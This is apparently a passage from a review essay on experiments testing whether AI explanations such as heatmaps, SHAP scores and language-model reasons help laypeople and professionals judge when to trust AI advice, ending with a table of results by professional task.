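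One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either a text heatmap made with LIME or phrases chosen by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Some versions explained only the AI's answer, while others also explained the second most likely answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either they or the AI alone. Adding a heatmap for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people and the AI together also did better than either alone, and explanations again did not improve the result. The phrases chosen by a person worked no better than those chosen by LIME.

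The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

Every group with AI support saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how explanations compare with an answer alone. Explanations had to improve on an answer shown with a confidence score, which is a harder test but a fair one, since most models can easily produce such a score.

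### When checking is worth the effort

Why would people accept a wrong answer that comes with reasons they could examine? One possibility is that examining them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

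$$qB>C.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $B$ is the value of getting the right answer instead, and $C$ is the effort required by the easiest way to check. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the advice is wrong one time in five. Checking then gains 2 cents on average, so anyone who wouldn't make the effort for 2 cents does better to accept the advice.

An explanation can change this decision only by lowering $C$. If the task is easy, people can check the answer by doing the task themselves, so the explanation saves them little effort. If the task and the explanation are both difficult, people will often accept the advice without reading the reasons. Explanations should reduce overreliance when the answer is hard to find but the explanation makes it easy to check.

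Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments rarely met this condition. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographed meals, for example, judging each ingredient on the list took about as much effort as judging the whole meal.

In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the AI's answer. This reduction in overreliance was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

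These results are evidence against the view that people simply can't resist a computer's advice. But the task was unusually favourable, because few decisions can be checked so easily and with such certainty. A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to trace, and anyone who traces it knows for certain whether it leads out.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mainly argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever method produces the explanation, so a faithful account of the AI's reasoning is not enough. The loan applicant's SHAP scores can show an officer why the model gave her 20 points, but not whether she would repay. The officer could, however, check a recorded debt against her bank statement. By this argument, explanations would help officers catch errors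 in the records much more than errors in the model's judgement.

Fok also separates two ways of judging whether someone relied on AI appropriately. One is based on whether the advice turned out to be right, and the other on whether following it was a sensible strategy. Someone who would be right half the time alone, and can't check a model that is right three quarters of the time, does well to follow it. But an experimenter who judges by outcomes will record overreliance whenever the model is wrong.

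The argument could be circular if researchers called an explanation easy to verify only after seeing that it had helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by varying the difficulty themselves. For other tasks, researchers would first have to measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and then measure their decisions.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

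Three newer experiments provide a partial test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), university students with backgrounds in science and technology solved visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions. Each puzzle involved choosing which of eight pictures completed a pattern of shapes, while the LSAT questions and their possible answers were in words. The students earned 10 shekels for every correct answer.

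In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text from a language model or an occlusion heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Confidence, rated on a five-point scale, barely changed after students saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

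In the second experiment, 100 other students were split into five groups of 20, and each student solved ten visual puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI support were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who read a language model's explanation replaced 16.2% of the wrong answers with the right one, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but with groups of 20, even a large effect could miss it.

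The logic questions gave a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions on which ChatGPT-5 was right six times:

| Support | Accuracy | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
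| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The students were significantly more accurate with the language model's explanations than with any other kind of support. They followed the AI more often but also corrected more of its errors, so they became better at telling when it was wrong. Explanations are supposed to achieve this but seldom do. Even so, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

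This fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The idea does not easily explain why the expert's explanations helped much less than the language model's, since they were also written arguments about the same questions. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences. The language model may have spelled out more of the steps, but the experiment did not vary length or detail separately.

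The two tasks also used different models, so the contrast may be partly due to the newer model giving better explanations. The logic experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the students and the AI achieved complementary performance. The error recovery figures are based on only four wrong answers, which were the same for everyone. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which suggests that one is a misprint. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but someone should repeat the experiment with more questions and a wider range of errors.

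### Persuasive stories, used cars and parole

A written explanation from a language model doesn't always help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

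None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. They did not increase reliance further, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

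These explanations were in words, like those in the logic experiment, but they gave readers little to verify. An explanation might mention that a student has missed few classes and wants to go to university, but the reader can already see that in the student's record and can't tell from it for certain whether the student passed.

Used cars fall somewhere in between, because a buyer can look at the photographs and judge the price. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and technical details, and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a written explanation.

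Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This was significant on the preregistered one-sided test, though the usual two-sided interval just reaches zero. Accuracy improved because people accepted more of the correct advice (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without). They also overruled less of the wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without), but that difference was not significant. This is one of the studies that favour explanations, but it offers no evidence that people got better at spotting errors. Even the best-performing group was less accurate (66.9%) than the AI, so people in every group would have done better on average by copying it.

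The same experiment tested whether it helps to show separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People who saw both accepted correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The overall gain in accuracy was not significant. If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

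Most of the harm came when the two verdicts agreed. People then overruled only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, although their agreement looked like confirmation from two sources. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference to what people did.

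Explanations can also be meant to make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which features contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts, and balanced the profiles so that men and women, and Black and White candidates, had the same criminal histories and were equally likely to have reoffended.

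Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. But the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates fell from an average of 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates fell similarly. Participants found the system harder to use with the chart, which lowered its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

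The headline result has a serious problem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and the researchers ignored the direction of each gap. Someone who judges only four candidates of each race will often be right about three of one and two of the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. Participants who were right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race would, by chance alone, show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, close to the reported figures.

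Judging by the arithmetic, the unequal numbers of decisions across conditions seem to have mattered, although Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the effect was not significant. They also report a rise in the share of parole refusals that were correct, from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the chart. The 45% is puzzling. Half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must also have been right about more than half of their refusals. The average was probably low because a few participants refused hardly anyone in their eight decisions. The study would be far more informative if each condition had the same number of decisions.

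### Other ways to reduce overreliance

If explanations often fail to help people catch errors, a designer could instead make people think before they see the AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise, Buçinca and two colleagues tested several ways to do this, such as making people decide first or wait for the AI's help. These methods reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

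Deciding first also gives people an answer to defend. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, students whose answer differed from the AI's switched 82% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own answer, but 36% if they had the highest. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for which answer was right. Confident people are therefore less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less likely to fix a wrong one.

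A second option, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, is to present evidence for and against each possible answer. Mishra and colleagues summarise his view as treating an explanation as evidence to weigh instead of support for a conclusion the system has already reached. A loan officer, for example, would see the reasons for approving and for refusing an applicant, and then decide. In the full version of the proposal, the system makes no recommendation.

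Bansal and colleagues tested explanations close to Miller's proposal, but they still showed people the AI's recommendation. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting words in favour of both answers increased overreliance less than explaining only the AI's choice, but it also helped less when the AI was right. The main experiment added a version that explained both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in uncertain cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer didn't help them find a better one. Participants were also less likely to call the explanations useful when they always covered both answers. These results don't settle whether Miller's full proposal would work, because people who see a recommendation may read the evidence as a comment on it.

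Showing the AI's confidence takes less work than explaining its answer, and people can read it at a glance. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, the AI is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The neural network that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews was badly calibrated at first, so they corrected its scores using separate data before showing them to anyone. People who saw the corrected scores did as well as those who also saw explanations. No group saw only the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confidence scores themselves contributed. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which adding information about uncertainty to a prediction improved people's decisions.

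Showing users a model's confidence does not help when the model is confident in its wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues found that on the visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities had the highest accuracy and error recovery, though neither advantage was significant. On the logic questions, students who saw the probabilities had an accuracy of 47.0%, slightly below that of students who saw only the answer. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which encouraged students to trust answers they should have doubted.

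A program can also use the probabilities to decide whether the person or the AI answers. Cohen and colleagues tested this on the puzzle data by accepting the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the student's. This would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding everything themselves. The researchers calculated this from existing answers, so a new experiment might find a smaller gain. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the idea some support, since it found that people and AI did better together when they divided up the work. But if a bank let its model settle the clear cases, nobody would review the applicants about whom the model is confident but wrong.

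The last option is to let people learn from results. In most experiments, people see a few dozen cases and never find out whether they were right, so they can't learn when the AI tends to fail. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten of them had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

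The reanalysis compared people working with AI with whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 worse. When they got both, it did 0.30 better, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it may have had no real advantage. In studies without explanations, feedback was not associated with better results. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how far to trust them.

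This is plausible and would explain many of the disappointing results. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have to test the idea directly. Two of the experiments above, by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, also count against a strong version of it. In both, people learned after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. The feedback alone may have taught them when to rely on the AI.

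Feedback also has to arrive soon enough for people to learn from it. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Its officers could instead practise on old loans, seeing the model's score before each decision and the outcome after it, but they would learn only about borrowers the bank had approved.

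## What experiments with professionals found

Unlike online workers who trace mazes or rate beer reviews, radiologists and factory inspectors can check an explanation against their professional knowledge, so they might notice when a heatmap highlights something irrelevant. Two trials of heatmaps with professionals had nearly opposite results.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran one experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and another with radiologists in the United States. In both, they randomly assigned people to see the AI's score for each image either alone or with a heatmap. Participants knew that a score below 90 out of 100 suggested a problem and that the AI could be wrong.

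The 48 factory workers averaged almost 14 years of experience. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. The 113 radiologists, who were about as experienced, looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
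|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless images that people passed and the share of faulty images that they caught. Someone who approved every board would score 50%. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy significantly in both experiments and did not slow people down. People with heatmaps also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which got 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

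Explanations are supposed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and the heatmaps appear to have helped the factory workers do both. Workers with heatmaps judged about ten more of the 200 boards correctly than workers without them, and nearly all of that gain came from accepting correct advice. Rejecting more wrong advice added only about half a board per worker, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five boards.

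The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms, on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14. They also overruled less of the AI's wrong advice, though the AI again made only five mistakes, so this difference could easily be chance. Whether they really outperformed the AI depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. The AI alone was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays and the radiologists with heatmaps about 40, but the AI missed two of the seven lesions and the radiologists missed fewer than one on average.

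Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the results can't show how much the AI itself helped. About one image in seven was faulty, which is a higher share than these professionals usually see. The factory heatmaps were also an unusual kind of explanation. They marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so they gave workers information about the board as well as the model.

### A model built to be wrong

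Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice a bad model in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Wiens, one of the researchers, told Michigan Engineering that explanations could reduce the risk from biased models if they helped clinicians recognise the models' incorrect reasoning.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with predictions from either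 a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports how far each model changed this:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

With heatmaps, the clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, but most of the harm remained. The clinicians worked from written cases, and they might have been more careful with a patient in front of them, or less careful at the end of a night shift.

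### Why the results differ

Factory workers could check a heatmap just by looking at whether the highlighted spot had the component shown in the reference picture. This fits the argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. The clinicians had an even harder job, because they had to weigh the X-ray against symptoms and laboratory results.

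The effect of explanations also depends on how good the model is. When an AI is right about 195 boards out of 200, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will help. Heatmaps raised radiologists' acceptance of correct advice by 9.7 points and lowered their rejection of wrong advice by 6.9 points. If radiologists reacted the same way to a worse model, heatmaps would still improve their ordinary accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 42% of the time. Most models that hospitals buy should easily pass that threshold, but a badly biased one might not, at least for the patients affected by the bias.

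The last difference is whether the explanation reveals the kind of mistake the model makes. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of error in the factory. A heatmap that highlights a speck of dust shows the worker what went wrong. If a medical model treated signs of old age as evidence of pneumonia, the mistake would be harder to see because age has no single location on an X-ray. The heatmap might highlight the ribs, which a busy clinician could dismiss as noise, or part of a lung, which would look sensible. Heatmaps can also highlight things a model does not rely on, as with the hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' hand X-rays. Clinicians who have seen many imprecise heatmaps have little reason to be alarmed by another.

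Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why the standard model produced a gain of only 1.5 points. The clinicians also saw explanations from the biased model, which may have lowered their trust in the good ones. If so, the clinicians noticed something wrong but applied their doubts to the wrong cases.

The two trials differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Researchers could find out by giving the same radiologists two flawed models, one that makes mistakes about a visible spot and one that relies on something spread across the whole image.

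### Professionals who reject good advice

Professionals often accept too little advice from AI, whereas experiments with the public mostly raise worries about people accepting too much. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 brain scans. Everyone saw each scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer and marks on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial.

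Rejecting correct advice hurt doctors' performance more than accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was usually right. It was right on about 40 of the 50 scans, so a doctor who rejected 10% of the correct advice would make about as many errors as one who accepted 40% of the wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that the marks reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

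It is less clear how much the marks added to the plain answer. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy, which would raise a doctor who is right 80% of the time to 88%. But this figure compares correct, marked advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the answer itself and leaves out cases where the AI was wrong.

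Primary care doctors were even more reluctant in Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published under a different title in August 2026. The 153 doctors each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. They saw the AI's answer either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a text by a language model. Half of them saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, and the other half saw it afterwards.

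The doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The AI was right in roughly 79% of cases, so they would have done far better by copying its answer. They seem to have treated its answer as one more possibility to consider, because the right answer was among their three choices about 60% of the time with AI, up from 16% without it.

Explanations did not help doctors take the AI's advice. The gain was largest with the answer alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the language model's text (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant. But doctors who read the text were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

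Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's errors, since wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doctors were right only about one time in nine and had very little accuracy to lose. Better evidence is that 320 medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

The 623 members of the public in the same study had an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles. With the language model's text, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the AI's answer alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. A bank that gave its loan officers and applicants the same explanation would have to account for a similar difference between professionals and the public.

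### Tutors who trusted themselves

People who know better than the AI have good reason to be reluctant to take its advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. All participants first learned the principles of good praise, such as praising effort instead of talent, and then judged whether tutors had praised students well. GPT-4 gave them advice, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time, and explained it with a written reason, highlighted words, or both.

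| | Tutors' accuracy | Online participants' accuracy | Tutors' seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 |
| Answer alone | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 |
| Answer and written reason | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 |
| Answer and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 |
| Answer and both | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 |

Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people took nearly twice as long when they had them. Written reasons led people to accept more of the AI's advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference in either case, and neither group was as accurate as the AI.

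Chen and colleagues describe a paradox in which experts do worse because they override correct advice. When shown only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong in 20.6% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13.4% for online participants. But without AI, the tutors judged praise no better than the online participants did, and they were young, with an average age of 22. The experiment shows what happens when professional training doesn't make people more accurate at the task. This situation is fairly common, but it makes the experiment a weak test of expertise.

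### When the answer does most of the work

Several other trials with professionals found that most or all of the benefit came from the AI's answer. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 87 optometrists decided which patients to refer to a specialist for glaucoma. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, but the optometrists ignored much of its good advice. Explanations did not improve their decisions, and post-hoc explanations made them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

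A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The further 0.8-point increase was not statistically significant, and with 35 participants only a fairly large increase would have been.

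Explanations improved dermatologists' average accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024). Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% when the AI also named and located features that dermatologists look for, such as lines radiating from the edge. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. More experienced dermatologists did not benefit more or less than others.

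The study always showed the 16 images without explanations first and then the same images with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images again. The model had also learned from dermatologists' annotations to recognise these features, so its explanations were largely part of its design. The study is therefore better evidence for building a model around its users' vocabulary than for adding an explanation afterwards.

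A study is also more likely to find a benefit if it leaves out cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so any increase in agreement with the AI counted as an increase in accuracy.

Explanations rarely save professionals time. They made no difference to speed in the factory or among the radiologists, and they slowed the tutors down. On the brain scans, doctors were about two seconds faster with correct, marked advice than without AI, but the difference was not significant. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (April 2026), a study of ophthalmologists, examines speed separately, alongside accuracy and how explanations fit into clinical work. A few extra seconds per case would matter much more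 to someone who reads hundreds of scans than to someone who refers one patient a day.

### Few tests at work

About two thirds of American physicians were using machine learning in their practice by late 2024, according to a survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. But almost everything known about how explanations affect professionals comes from studies that used prepared cases with known answers.

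The Siemens experiment came closest to real work. It took place in the factory, with the company's own products and most of one shift's workforce, and participants got only their usual pay. But the workers were taking a test, and nobody tracked the boards afterwards to see how many defects reached customers.

The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. Some of the eight followed AI systems in use, while others were controlled experiments or surveys, including one whose 118 participants were not medical experts. Medical imaging has received far more attention than most specialties, yet it has at best a handful of careful field studies. None of the trials described here involved loan officers, so a bank that wanted to know whether explanations help its staff would have to run its own trial.

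A field study would also have to last a long time, because the AI's errors may be rare and outcomes can take months to appear. Researchers could shorten the wait by mixing a few old cases with known outcomes into the day's work, as long as nobody acted on the answers.

### What doctors and patients prefer

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients rated explanations of AI diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes or described the mechanism of a disease. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

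This makes sense if patients want to know what they could have done, or could still do, differently. But people can be satisfied with an explanation they don't understand, and Xuan and colleagues found that many people misread counterfactuals. People standing in for patients also aren't worried about an illness of their own, while a real patient may not welcome being told that a lower weight would have changed the diagnosis.

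*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* asked 63 surgeons and physicians about a system that advises on ordering blood products before an operation. They rated how much they would like to use it often on a five-point scale, averaging 2.97 with the result alone, 3.63 with SHAP scores added, and 4.08 with both the scores and a clinical interpretation. This suggests that doctors want SHAP scores translated into medical terms. The ratings don't measure whether doctors would order the right amount of blood.

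### Evidence by task

The table shows what adding an explanation to the AI's answer did for each professional task.

| Task | Effect of the explanation | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects on circuit boards | Clear benefit | Very accurate AI, defects visible to the eye |
| Finding lung lesions on X-rays | Benefit from fewer false alarms | No more lesions found |
| Telling melanomas from moles | Small benefit | Explained images always came second |
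| Finding bleeding on brain scans | Probable benefit | Clearest figure is a comparison with no AI |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure with a biased AI | No significant benefit | A small benefit remains possible |
| Diagnosing skin conditions in primary care | No benefit | Photographs only, without patients' histories |
| Referring patients for glaucoma | No benefit, more overreliance | AI far more accurate than the optometrists |
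| Reading brain scans as a neurosurgeon | No significant benefit | Only 35 participants |
| Judging tutors' praise | No significant benefit, slower decisions | Tutors no better than laypeople at the task |
| Ordering blood products | Opinions only | Quality of decisions unknown |

All four tasks with some evidence of benefit involve looking at an image, and in each the explanation pointed to a place the professional could look at again. A loan file has no such place, so these results provide little evidence about whether a list of scores would help a loan officer.
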